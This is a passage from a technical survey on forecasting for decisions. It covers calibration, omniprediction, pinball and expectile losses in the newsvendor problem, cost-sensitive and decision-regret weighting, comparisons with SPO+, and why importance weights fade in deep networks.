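| 1 | 4 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 28.0 |

The seller could instead retrain the quantile model, which is easy for one product if the new costs are known in time and the old records are available. Retraining is harder when one forecast has many users. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone has an infectious disease. Someone might use the same probability to decide whether to go for a walk and whether to work in a nursing home, where a mistake is far more serious. Future treatments may also bring costs that nobody can specify today.

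Adjusting a model's output afterwards doesn't always solve the problem. In another of their examples, an event has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are features. For any given costs of false alarms and missed cases, a straight line through the origin separates the cases that call for action from the rest, and its slope depends on the costs. A linear classifier trained for one set of costs therefore ranks the cases in the wrong order for another, and moving its threshold can't correct the order. Someone who knows the probability only has to change the threshold.

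### Forecasts that many decision makers can rely on

Nobody can learn the true probabilities exactly, but imperfect forecasts can still guide decisions if they are calibrated. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 0.3 happen 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other value. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that users who have only a calibrated forecast to go on can't do better than to act as if its probabilities were correct, whatever their payoffs.

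But calibration doesn't make a forecast informative. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is calibrated but of little use. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) adds that a calibrated forecast can be much more useful to one person than to another. If a forecaster only sorts days by whether rain is more or less likely than not, and gives the correct average probability for each group, that is enough for someone who takes an umbrella at 50 percent. Someone who cancels a wedding party at 90 percent would also need to know which days in the rainier group reach that threshold.

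With many possible outcomes, calibration also takes a great deal of data. A skin-disease model gives a probability to each of several diagnoses, and the number of distinct forecasts to check can grow exponentially with the number of diagnoses. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose checking only the differences that could change somebody's decision. A forecaster is *decision calibrated* for a family of losses if, for every loss ℓ and decision rule δ in the family,

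the average of ℓ(ŷ, δ(p̂(x))) = the average of ℓ(y, δ(p̂(x))),

where p̂(x) is the forecast, ŷ is an outcome drawn at random from it, and y is the real outcome. Users can then work out in advance what any of these rules will cost on average. It follows that the rule that looks cheapest according to the forecasts really is the cheapest of them.

Zhao and colleagues prove that when each user has at most K actions, the data needed grow only polynomially with K and the number of outcomes. Such a user divides the possible forecasts into at most K regions with flat boundaries, one for each action, much as the cones divided the cost forecasts for a linear problem. The algorithm searches for the division whose regions have the largest average forecast errors. It then corrects the forecasts in each region by their average error and repeats.

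Zhao and colleagues tested this on images of seven kinds of skin lesion. In an example where a hospital decides whether to treat, the hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than the forecasts implied. After the correction, the two almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions, the decisions improved only slightly, so the main gain was in predicting their losses. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) objects that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, even though it needs few samples. In practice, Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp regions with smooth ones so that they can search by gradient descent.

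### Omniprediction

Decision calibration compares different ways of using the same forecast. Gopalan and colleagues want a forecast to compete with models trained specifically for each loss. Let C be a benchmark class of rules that turn features into actions, such as all small decision trees, and let L be a family of losses. A forecaster f is an *omnipredictor* for L and C, with error δ, if for every loss ℓ in L there is a function k such that

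the average of ℓ(y, k(f(x))) ≤ the lowest average of ℓ(y, c(x)) over all rules c in C, plus δ.

The function k turns a probability into an action. In their construction it depends on the loss but uses no further data.

Their central theorem gives a way to build such a forecaster for yes-or-no outcomes. The forecaster divides the cases into groups and forecasts for each group the frequency p of the event within it. It is *multicalibrated* if, for every rule c in C, the absolute covariance between c(x) and the outcome within a group averages at most α across the groups. A multicalibrated forecaster is an omnipredictor with error 2αB for all convex losses whose slope is at most B. For example, the error is 0.08 when α = 0.01 and B = 4.

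The proof looks at one group at a time. A rule c may prescribe different actions for different cases in the group, but its covariance with the outcome is small, so its average action is nearly the same whether or not the event happens. Because the loss is convex, replacing the varied actions with their overall average can therefore raise the expected loss only slightly. So c does hardly better than a single fixed action for the whole group, and the best fixed action is the one that k computes from p.

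The theorem doesn't assume that C contains the true process, so it partly addresses the worry about misspecified models. But it guarantees only a match with the best rule in C, which may be poor, and Gopalan and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail for losses that aren't convex. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that an omnipredictor remains one if its forecasts move part of the way towards the true probabilities.

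Early methods needed far more data than training for a single loss. For an error of ε, one procedure from 2023 needed a number of records proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, compared with 1/ε² for a single loss. Halving the error would take 1,024 times as many records instead of four times as many. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) nearly closed this gap for yes-or-no outcomes and a broad family of losses, including all bounded convex ones. It did so by replacing full calibration with the weaker condition that errors average out among the forecasts on either side of any threshold.

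Simple forecasters can be enough to serve many losses at once. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) considers a method from 1955 that sorts cases by an existing forecast, replaces the forecasts with observed frequencies, and merges neighbouring groups whose frequencies are in the wrong order. The adjusted forecasts do about as well as those from any other order-preserving adjustment, for all losses at once. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, study forecasters that compute a weighted sum of the features and convert it to a probability. Earlier work combined a number of these sums proportional to 1/ε² to achieve an error of ε. Bateni and colleagues prove that one sum is enough, with no error, for a family of losses that includes squared error, if the actions are bounded and the population is fully known. They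 also show that, for any fixed number of outcome classes and under a condition on the features, a sample size proportional to 1/ε² is sufficient and in the worst case necessary.

Small calibration errors can still cause bad decisions when a user's choice changes abruptly at a threshold. If many forecasts lie just above 0.5 and the true frequency is just below it, a user who acts whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5 makes the wrong choice for all of them. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) shows that forecasts can have an arbitrarily small error on a standard smooth measure of calibration and still fail for some losses. Adding a little random noise to the forecasts before using them restores a guarantee, with an error on the order of the square root of the calibration error.

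### Many dimensions, wrong shapes and slow optimization

Most of these results concern yes-or-no events or a few classes, whereas a shipment planner needs a joint forecast of demand at twelve locations. Even three levels of demand at each location give 3¹², or 531,441, combinations, and no company has enough records to estimate a separate probability for each. Predicting even a single real-valued outcome can take a lot of computation. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) gives a running time for general convex losses that grows exponentially with roughly 1/ε^(2/3), where ε is the allowed error, an improvement on 1/ε.

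Bertsimas and Kallus avoid estimating all those probabilities. Each past day in their weighted list comes with the demand at all twelve locations, so the list preserves how those demands vary together. But similar days are still hard to find when there are many features. When they added irrelevant features to the shipment problem, some of the weighted methods got worse, though trees and random forests hardly did.

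A forecaster can reduce the difficulty by assuming a particular shape for the distribution, but that shape may be wrong. Suppose demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, and the seller fits a bell curve by maximum likelihood. With the original costs, the seller orders 184 papers instead of the optimal 161, and the expected cost is 163.4 instead of 160.9. With equal unit costs, the seller orders 100 instead of the optimal 69, and the expected cost is 6 percent above the minimum. Training with the pinball loss has an advantage here as long as the costs stay the same, because the forecast needs to get only one quantile right.

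Liu extends the objection from the two-route example to whole distributions, because standard distances between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can also be large where the decision is obvious. However, Liu notes that training on prediction loss can need less data than training on decision loss if the model family contains the true process.

The optimization step can also be slow, because it has to average the cost over many outcomes. Bertsimas and Kallus prove that it takes polynomial time when the cost is convex in the action and the set of allowed actions is also convex. Only cases with positive weight enter the average, so using twenty nearest neighbours means averaging over twenty scenarios, however long the records are. With a single decision tree, the planner can solve one problem for each bin in advance and look up the answer when needed. With linear costs,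 the weighted mean is enough, so the step is no slower than with a point forecast.

The theorem doesn't cover whole-number decisions with nonlinear costs, such as choosing which depots to open before demand is known. Each demand scenario adds its own shipping plan to the problem, so a planner may have to use fewer scenarios or accept an approximate solution.

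## The case for writing costs into the penalty

A planner who works from a full distribution has to average the cost over many possible outcomes before each decision. If the planner already knows the costs when training starts, a designed penalty avoids that work. The designer changes the loss so that expensive errors count for more and trains the model as usual, and the planner acts on its single-number forecast. This often takes only a few lines of code, and the same change works for a linear model or a neural network.

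*A Visualization for Comparative Analysis of Regression Models* (2026) gives a typical example with two neural networks that forecast how long a machine part will last. Overestimating is the worse mistake because the part may fail in use, while underestimating only brings maintenance forward. The networks differ only in their loss. One loss penalizes overestimates about six times as heavily as underestimates and the other only twice as heavily, which pushes the first network towards more cautious forecasts. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) uses a pinball loss with weights of three to one, because the designers judged that missing a real fault was worse than calling out an engineer for nothing.

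### Unequal costs and the pinball loss

Clive Granger argued for this kind of change in 1969, in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (reprinted in 2001). Forecasters normally assumed that the cost of an error grows with its square, which Granger thought unrealistic in economics and management. He suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast. If equal errors in either direction cost the same, the constant can be zero under fairly general conditions. If the cost is proportional to the size of the error but rises faster in one direction, a simple formula gives the constant.

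The newspaper seller's cost has exactly this shape. Let u be the cost of each paper short, o the cost of each paper left over, and q = u/(u + o) the critical quantile. Ordering Q when demand is D costs

u × max(D − Q, 0) + o × max(Q − D, 0) = (u + o) × [q × max(D − Q, 0) + (1 − q) × max(Q − D, 0)].

The square bracket is the pinball loss for level q, so the training loss equals the seller's actual cost up to the constant factor u + o. This cost is also the decision loss, because a seller who knew demand would pay nothing. The argument about one more paper showed that the q-quantile minimizes this cost, so it also minimizes the pinball loss. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* gives a proof that doesn't depend on the shape of the demand distribution.

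The order can also depend on features. Fitting a + b × temperature with the pinball loss is called *quantile regression*, which *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) traces back to the statisticians Koenker and Bassett. *Applying Deep Learning to the Newsvendor Problem* (2016) replaces the line with a neural network. Misspecification does less harm here than it did with the two routes. Even if the true quantile follows a curve, training finds the straight line whose orders would have cost least on the past days. The gradient is also useful, because raising a forecast by one paper saves 4 when the forecast is below demand and costs 1 when it is above.

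### When a constant offset is not enough

Granger's constant works when the spread of the errors never changes. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, extended the result to a spread that varies. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and with the seller's kind of cost, the best forecast is

μ + σ × Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the q-quantile. The offset should therefore grow and shrink with σ. Suppose the seller adds 16.8 papers every day, which is right when σ is 20. On a quiet day with σ = 5, the best offset is 4.2 and the expected cost is 7.0. Adding 16.8 costs 16.8, which is worse than the 10.0 from ordering the mean. Christoffersen and Diebold found the same reversal in general: when the spread is small enough, the plain mean beats a constant offset.

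Costs also vary, and in *Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting Through Dynamic Cost Asymmetry*, Casadei, Grupp and colleagues (2025) estimate them from records for each of Amazon's delivery stations. Forecasting too high leaves a station overstaffed, and forecasting too low leads to overtime. They divide each station's past costs from each kind of error by the number of packages involved, then shift the forecast until the two risks balance. If a surplus package costs twice as much as a missing one, the chance that demand falls below the forecast should be one third, as the newsvendor rule also requires.

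In a replay of 2024 for the European network, the method would have saved $5.1 million, about a fifth of the $25.7 million that perfect forecasts would have saved. On average, about 40 percent of each adjustment reduced the forecast error, and the rest increased it. The method still saved money because it shifted errors in the direction that cost less.

Some costs don't follow straight lines. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, used a loss that Varian had introduced for valuing property. For an error Δ, the forecast minus the outcome, it is

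b × (e^(aΔ) − aΔ − 1).

If a is positive, the loss rises almost exponentially for over-forecasts and almost linearly for under-forecasts. For a bell curve with variance v, the best forecast is the mean minus av/2. Zellner showed that the ordinary least-squares forecast has a higher expected loss than this biased one whatever the true parameters are. He concluded that economists shouldn't treat biased forecasts as proof of irrationality. For example, professional forecasters had mostly underestimated inflation, but economists couldn't tell from the errors alone whether this was deliberate.

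The designer has to get the penalty's shape right as well as its direction. With a = −0.084, this loss also gives the newspaper seller a margin of 16.8 when σ is 20. When σ falls to 10, the margin drops to 4.2, but it should be 8.4.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the corresponding rule for classification. Suppose a bank loses 9 when it approves a fraudulent payment and 1 when it blocks a genuine one. If p is the probability of fraud, blocking has the lower expected loss when 9p exceeds 1 − p, that is, when p is above 0.1. A standard classifier in effect uses a threshold of 0.5. Elkan proved that weighting each negative case (here, each genuine payment) by t/(1 − t) in training moves the threshold to any chosen value t. For the bank, the weight is 1/9. Out of 100 payments with a fraud probability of 0.1, 90 are genuine and 10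 fraudulent. The weight makes the 90 count as 10, so the classifier treats the odds of fraud as even, which puts these payments exactly at its 0.5 threshold.

The weights can also differ from case to case, so that a missed fraud of $5,000 counts for more than one of $50. But hand-written costs can be inconsistent. Elkan points to a published credit dataset whose cost table assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash in both cases.

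For Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers, though, Elkan advised training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the estimated probabilities, because reweighting changes these classifiers little. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, later compared both approaches on nine real datasets. The choice of decision threshold generally affected costs more than the choice of training loss, and adjusting the threshold alone worked better than adjusting both. This favours estimating probabilities first for yes-or-no decisions. Granger had moved towards a similar view by 1999, when he wrote in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* that forecasters generally need to provide the whole distribution.

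### Weighting cases by their decision loss

A route through a city has no fixed price for an overestimate. Half a minute too much on one stretch of road may change nothing or may send the driver the wrong way, depending on all the other forecasts. Lawless and Zhou (2022), in *A Note on Task-Aware Loss via Reweighing Prediction Loss by Decision-Regret*, therefore calculate the weights instead of asking a person for them. They fit a pilot model with squared error, work out the decision loss of its forecasts on every past case, and fit the model again with

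weight = ν × decision loss + (1 − ν),

where ν is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that on one day the pilot makes the earlier forecast of 36 and 35 minutes for the two roads, which costs the driver 10 minutes. With ν = 0.8, that day has a weight of 8.2. A day on which the pilot led to the right road has a weight of 0.2. With ν = 1, such days would drop out of the training altogether.

They tested this on shortest routes across a 5 × 5 grid, using linear regression to predict costs that followed curves. When the curves were pronounced, the weights cut the decision loss by 30 to 60 percent, and the gain persisted with more data. The weights made little difference to random forests, which can already fit curves. An unweighted forest generally did better than the weighted regression, so in this test a more flexible model helped more than a better penalty.

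Lawless and Zhou also report results similar to those of SPO+, Elmachtoub and Grigas's surrogate for the decision loss, which requires solving the decision problem repeatedly during training. The comparison somewhat favours the weights, because SPO+ had a five-minute limit and they reported whichever of five values of ν did best on the test data.

A designer can also put the weight on possible actions. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (Garriga, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how patients respond to different doses of a treatment. It gives extra weight to errors near the dose the current model would recommend, because an error about a clearly unsuitable dose rarely matters. Other doses keep some weight in case the recommendation is wrong. The paper proves that positive weights leave the ideal solution unchanged if the model family contains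 the truth, so the weights matter only when data are limited or the model can't fit everything. The weights lowered the decision loss for several estimation methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data. The paper also proves an upper limit on the decision loss, but one term in it doesn't shrink as the model improves.

*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) instead updates the weights throughout training, to reduce the largest decision losses.

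### A loss in three parts

Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026) developed this approach furthest in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression*. Their loss combines a weight for each case, a one-sided penalty and a normalization step. The table applies the penalty and the normalization step to five forecasts for the motorway and the back road, which actually take 30 and 40 minutes. The errors are averages over the two roads.

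| Forecast | Squared error | One-sided squared error | One-sided error after normalization (× 1,000) | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36, 35 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 12.1 | 10 |
| 44, 38 | 100 | 100 | 23.0 | 10 |
| 33, 37.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 10, 80 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60, 80 | 1,250 | 450 | 0 | 0 |

The weight for case i comes from a baseline model trained beforehand:

Cᵢ = decision loss of the baseline forecast / error of the baseline forecast.

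If the first two rows were baseline forecasts on two different days, Lawless and Zhou would give those days equal weights, because both forecasts lose 10 minutes. Schutte and colleagues would divide each loss by the forecast's error, giving weights of 10/30.5 = 0.33 and 10/100 = 0.10. The first day gets more weight because a smaller error caused the same loss. Each baseline forecast's weighted error then equals its decision loss of 10 minutes. Schutte and colleagues assume that decision loss changes in proportion to the error near the baseline, which they admit is an approximation.

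Cases with no decision loss get the average weight of the others, so that they still affect training. But with plain squared error and an average weight of 0.21, the harmless forecast of 10 and 80 would add about 210 to the total, far more than the two harmful ones together.

The one-sided penalty removes that charge. Forecasting too little time for the motorway and too much for the back road only makes the right choice look better, so neither error should count. Let w* be the best action for the true costs c, with w*ⱼ = 1 if it uses road j and 0 if it doesn't. For d forecasts, the loss is

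(1/d) × Σⱼ sⱼ × (ĉⱼ − cⱼ)²,

where sⱼ = 0 if w*ⱼ = 1 and ĉⱼ < cⱼ, or if w*ⱼ = 0 and ĉⱼ > cⱼ. Otherwise sⱼ = 1.

If this loss is zero, the decision loss is zero too, for any problem with a linear cost and yes-or-no choices. To see why, take any other allowed action w. Where w*ⱼ = 1, zero loss means that ĉⱼ − cⱼ is at most zero, and wⱼ − w*ⱼ is also at most zero. Where w*ⱼ = 0, both differences are at least zero. Their product is therefore never negative, and adding up over all j gives

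ĉ·(w − w*) ≥ c·(w − w*) ≥ 0.

The second inequality holds because w* is the cheapest action under the true costs. So w* is also cheapest under the forecast. If w ties with w* under the forecast, both inequalities become equalities, so w is as cheap as w* under the true costs too.

The converse doesn't hold. The forecast of 33 and 37.5 leads to the right road but still has a positive loss. So does the forecast of 60 and 80, which is exactly twice the true times. Normalization deals with the second problem by dividing the forecasts and the true costs by their lengths, ‖ĉ‖ and ‖c‖, before comparing them. Both 30, 40 and 60, 80 become 0.6, 0.8, so the error disappears. The full loss for case i is

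Cᵢ × (1/d) × Σⱼ sⱼ × e(ĉⱼ/‖ĉ‖, cⱼ/‖c‖),

where e is the squared or the absolute error, and sⱼ compares the normalized values.

Schutte and colleagues also tried a more lenient one-sided penalty, which ignores any error too small to change the best action by itself. If only one travel time changed, the motorway's could rise to 40 minutes, or the back road's could fall to 30, before the driver should switch. A forecast of 39 minutes for the motorway and 31 for the back road is within both limits, so its loss is zero, but a driver who follows it will take the wrong road.

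### Results and solver calls

The first experiments used three problems with generated data: finding the shortest route across a 5 × 5 grid, a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set from 32 items within two capacity limits) and a travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest tour of 20 places). Schutte and colleagues ran each with 20 random seeds. The table gives the average decision loss on test data, relative to training with squared error.

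| Training loss | Shortest route | Knapsack | Salesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| with case weights | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| with one-sided penalty | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| with normalization | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| with one-sided penalty and normalization | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| with all three | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Absolute error | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| with all three | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
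| SPO+ | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Normalization contributed most overall, followed by the one-sided penalty. With squared error, adding a component nearly always helped or made no difference. This was less reliable with absolute error, where normalization alone raised the salesperson figure from 0.71 to 0.86. The full loss with absolute error came close to SPO+ on all three problems but was slightly behind on the salesperson problem. The lenient penalty did very well on that problem, reaching 0.30 on its own.

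The designed loss needs far fewer solver calls than SPO+. With 1,000 training cases and 50 passes through the data, SPO+ solves 50,000 decision problems during training. The case weights need 1,000 calls, one for each case, and normalization needs none. The one-sided penalty and SPO+ both need the best action for each past case, which takes another 1,000 calls if the records don't already contain it.

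Updating the weights repeatedly didn't help. Lawless and Zhou had already found that second and third rounds made a negligible difference. Schutte and colleagues suggest that the first round improves the cases with large decision losses but worsens the others, and the next round shifts the weight back. They also tried averaging the models from all the rounds, but the gains did not justify solving every training case again in each round.

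They then tried larger problems, with three seeds each and a time limit of about an hour. The next table compares absolute error, using the one-sided penalty and normalization but no case weights, against the version of SPO+ that had the lowest decision loss. Some versions of SPO+ save time by solving a simplified problem or reusing earlier solutions.

| Problem | Designed loss | Training time | Best SPO+ version | Training time |
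|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing, 40 places | 0.31 | 12 s | 0.29 | 3,633 s |
| Salesperson, 100 places | 0.28 | 22 s | 0.11 | 3,603 s |
| Salesperson, 1,000 places | 0.58 | 280 s | 0.31 | 3,790 s |
| House-price knapsack, 100 houses | 0.84 | 16 s | 0.81 | 53 s |
| House-price knapsack, 500 houses | 0.98 | 31 s | 0.75 | 316 s |
| House-price knapsack, 1,000 houses | 0.98 | 94 s | 0.77 | 294 s |

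On vehicle routing, the designed loss nearly matched SPO+ in a tiny fraction of the time. On the salesperson problems, SPO+ led to much better decisions when it had an hour to train. The choice of error also mattered. On the tour of 1,000 places, using the same two components with squared error gave results almost four times as bad as squared error alone.

The training times don't include finding the best actions for the past cases. On the largest salesperson problems, solving every training case once took more than an hour, which also ruled out using the case weights. The short training times are therefore realistic only if those solutions already exist.

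The weakest results came from the house-price knapsack, which uses Californian data and asks for the most valuable set of houses within several budget limits. With 500 or 1,000 houses, the designed loss was hardly better than squared error. Schutte and colleagues suspect this is because a single shared model forecasts each price from that house's own features. In their other problems, one common set of features determines all the forecasts together. To check, they ran a 500-item knapsack with common features, and the designed loss did well, with 0.62 for absolute error and 0.55 for squared error, against 0.57 for the best version of SPO+. But that problem also used generated data instead of real prices, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the features.

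## Where designed penalties break

The weak results on the large house-price knapsacks are consistent with a warning from Mortaz and Vinel (2021). They argue that a person can set the single penalty parameter a newsvendor problem needs, but that careful design may be hard when predictions, decisions and costs are related in more complicated ways. They therefore propose coupled validation, which keeps the loss unchanged and chooses hyperparameters by decision cost.

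Their experiments don't test this argument. All of them are newsvendor problems, including the one with real data, which uses the strength of concrete samples in place of demand. They think a person can set the penalty in a newsvendor problem, but none of the six methods they compare uses a hand-set penalty. The argument therefore depends on how hand-set penalties fail in practice, and they can fail even in a newsvendor problem.

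### Squared errors with unequal weights

Someone used to squared error might keep it and simply count shortages four times as heavily:

4 × (D − Q)² if demand exceeds the order, and (Q − D)² if it does not.

This resembles the pinball loss but leads to a different order. With the pinball loss, the best order balances the weighted probabilities of shortage and surplus. With squared errors, the effect of one more paper is proportional to the size of the miss, so the best order balances expected amounts:

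4 × expected units short = 1 × expected units left over.

The solution is the 0.8 *expectile* of demand. In general, the expectile at level α is the number e for which

α × E[max(D − e, 0)] = (1 − α) × E[max(e − D, 0)].

According to *Circular Expectiles* (2026), exactly one number satisfies this condition whenever demand has a finite mean. The 0.5 expectile is the mean, just as the 0.5 quantile is the median.

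For the newspaper seller, let z be the order's distance above the mean in standard deviations, and let L = φ(z) − (1 − Φ(z)) × z. The expected shortage is 20L papers and the expected surplus is 20(L + z), so the condition becomes 4L = L + z, or z = 3L. This gives z = 0.549 and L = 0.183, and the seller orders 111.0 papers. The expected cost is 100 × 0.183 + 11.0 = 29.3, compared with 28.0 for the quantile. The gap widens as the costs become more unequal:

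| Shortage cost to leftover cost | Best order | Expected cost | Order from weighted squares | Expected cost | Extra cost | Chance that this order covers demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 116.8 | 28.0 | 111.0 | 29.3 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 9 to 1 | 125.6 | 35.1 | 117.2 | 38.8 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 19 to 1 | 132.9 | 41.3 | 122.8 | 48.1 | 17% | 0.87 |

Even at 19 to 1, the wrong shape is far better than no penalty, since ordering the mean would cost 159.6.

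The designer could compensate with a larger weight, but the right weight depends on the distribution of demand. With squared errors, the weight ratio that gives the 0.8 quantile is about 8.5 to 1 if demand follows a bell curve, 16 to 1 if it is uniform, and almost exactly 4 to 1 if it is exponential. With the pinball loss, the ratio is 4 to 1 in every case.

People use weighted squares partly because the loss is smooth everywhere, while the pinball loss has a kink at zero. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric location-scale models* (2023) mentions this advantage, but also that weighted squares are sensitive to outliers. For the seven similar days in the nearest-neighbour example, the pinball loss gives an order of 118 and weighted squares give 113.9. If a clerk types 231 instead of 131 for the busiest day, the pinball order stays at 118, but the weighted-squares order rises to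 152.7.

The expectile is exactly right for some decisions. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes an investor who pays tax on profits but can't deduct all losses. With a tax rate of one half and no deduction, the investor should go ahead only if the 1/3 expectile of the return exceeds the price. Suppose a project returns 80 or 140 with equal probability. Its mean is 110, but its 1/3 expectile is 100. At a price of 100, the investor either loses 20 or gains 40 and keeps 20 after tax, and so breaks even on average. The paper shows that a quantile is instead the right threshold for a bet with a fixed loss and a fixed gain.

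Squared penalties can also suit cases where losses grow faster than the quantity lost, as they might when a hospital runs out of blood. *Non-parametric generalised newsvendor model* (2021) estimates the best order when the costs of shortage and surplus grow as the same power of the quantity, but leaves open the case of different powers. A designer therefore has to choose a power as well as a ratio between the two costs. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of call centres, uses a family of losses with both settings, where a power of 1 leads to quantiles and a power of 2 to expectiles.

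### Costs attached to the wrong error

The designer also has to know which error costs more. Mortaz and Vinel consider surplus the costlier error for most newsvendors, but the cost in their experiments, with their numbers filled in, is

20z + 500 × max(y − z, 0) + 50 × max(z − y, 0),

where z is the order and y is demand. The 500 multiplies the shortage, although they call it the surplus cost. The two terms seem to have changed places.

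The swap greatly changes the best order. Under the printed formula, the best order is the (500 − 20)/(500 + 50) = 0.87 quantile of demand. If the 500 belongs to surplus, as the names imply, it is the (50 − 20)/(50 + 500) = 0.05 quantile. With the newspaper seller's demand, these orders would be 122.8 and 67.9 papers, and choosing the wrong one would more than quadruple the expected cost, whichever version is correct. Mortaz and Vinel report that some of their models tend to underestimate demand and call this beneficial, which fits their wording but not the printed formula.

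This kind of mistake would also occur in coupled validation, or in any other procedure that takes its costs from the same formula.

It is also doubtful that surplus is usually the costlier error. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) gives the best order as the quantile at level

(p − v + B)/(p − g + B),

where p is the selling price, v the purchase cost, g the amount recovered on an unsold unit and B any further cost of a unit short. A shop that buys sandwiches for 3, sells them for 4 and throws away the rest should stock the 0.25 quantile. If the supplier refunds 2.50 for each unsold sandwich, the level rises to 1/1.5 = 0.67. One clause in a supply contract can therefore reverse the direction in which the forecast should lean.

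### Errors that interact

With one product, each kind of error has a fixed cost. This is no longer true when a decision depends on comparing several forecasts. Suppose a buyer can take only one of two items, A worth 10 and B worth 9, and picks the one with the higher forecast.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Item chosen | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | A | 0 |
| 13 | 9 | A | 0 |
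| 10 | 12 | B | 1 |
| 13 | 12 | A | 0 |

Overrating B by 3 causes a loss of 1 if the forecast for A is correct, but no loss if the forecast for A is also 3 too high. So no fixed penalty for overrating B by 3 is right in both cases.

No pair of separate penalties, p for the error in A and q for the error in B, can reproduce this table, whatever their shapes. The penalties in the top and bottom rows add up to p(0) + q(0) + p(3) + q(3), and so do the penalties in the two middle rows. But the decision losses add up to 0 for one pair of rows and 1 for the other, so even the best penalties must be wrong by at least a quarter in some row.

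The direction of the harmful error can also change. On a day when B is worth 11, the harmful error is underestimating it. If the buyer can afford both items, none of these errors matters. A fixed rule such as "overestimates of B count double" would be wrong on many days, however carefully the designer chose the factor of two.

With two actions, the designer can avoid this problem by treating the choice as a yes-or-no question and weighting each day by the loss from a wrong answer. This works because only the difference between the two forecasts matters. The method becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. A buyer who picks 5 items out of 20 has 15,504 possible selections and about 120 million pairs to compare. Most of those comparisons are irrelevant on any given day, but which ones matter depends on that day's values and limits.

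Mortaz and Vinel's argument is strongest here because the obstacle is in the structure of the decision, so choosing separate penalties more carefully wouldn't remove it. That doesn't rule out every designed loss, since Schutte and colleagues' normalization step makes the loss for forecasts of 13 and 12 less than a hundredth of the loss for forecasts of 10 and 12.

### Case weights that fade

A penalty can also weight errors correctly and still have almost no effect on the trained model. The weights matter when the model can't fit every training case. For example, a straight line can't pass through a hundred scattered points, and the weights influence which ones it misses. A large neural network may be able to fit all hundred points exactly, and then every weighted error is zero whatever the weights are.

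Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested the effect of class weights by training networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images. They gave one class up to 256 times as much weight as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those from unweighted training.

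On an average test image, 82 percent of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label. Models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78 percent of the time. The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the random variation, but even so, the weights appear to have had little effect. Deliberately mislabelling 5 percent of the training images made no real difference, but removing some of the images of one class shifted the predictions towards the other class.

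The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. People usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes over the training data, but its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle under the more extreme weights. Someone who stops training early may therefore find that weights work well. Byrd and Lipton also found that some of the effect returned with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters. This gives the designer a new problem, because the effect of a cost weight then depends on a setting unrelated to costs.

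A smaller study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), repeated some of these experiments and reached the same conclusion. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical explanation for classifiers.

Demand forecasting is regression rather than classification, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for regression with squared error, where "ERM" means ordinary unweighted training. Consider a linear model with two parameters, both starting at zero, and a single training case with features (1, 2) and outcome 10. Many parameter values fit this case perfectly, such as (10, 0) and (0, 5). But each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the parameters, so they can only reach points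 of the form (k, 2k), and the only perfect fit among these is (2, 4). Giving the case a weight of 100 instead of 1 changes the size of the steps, but they still lead to (2, 4).

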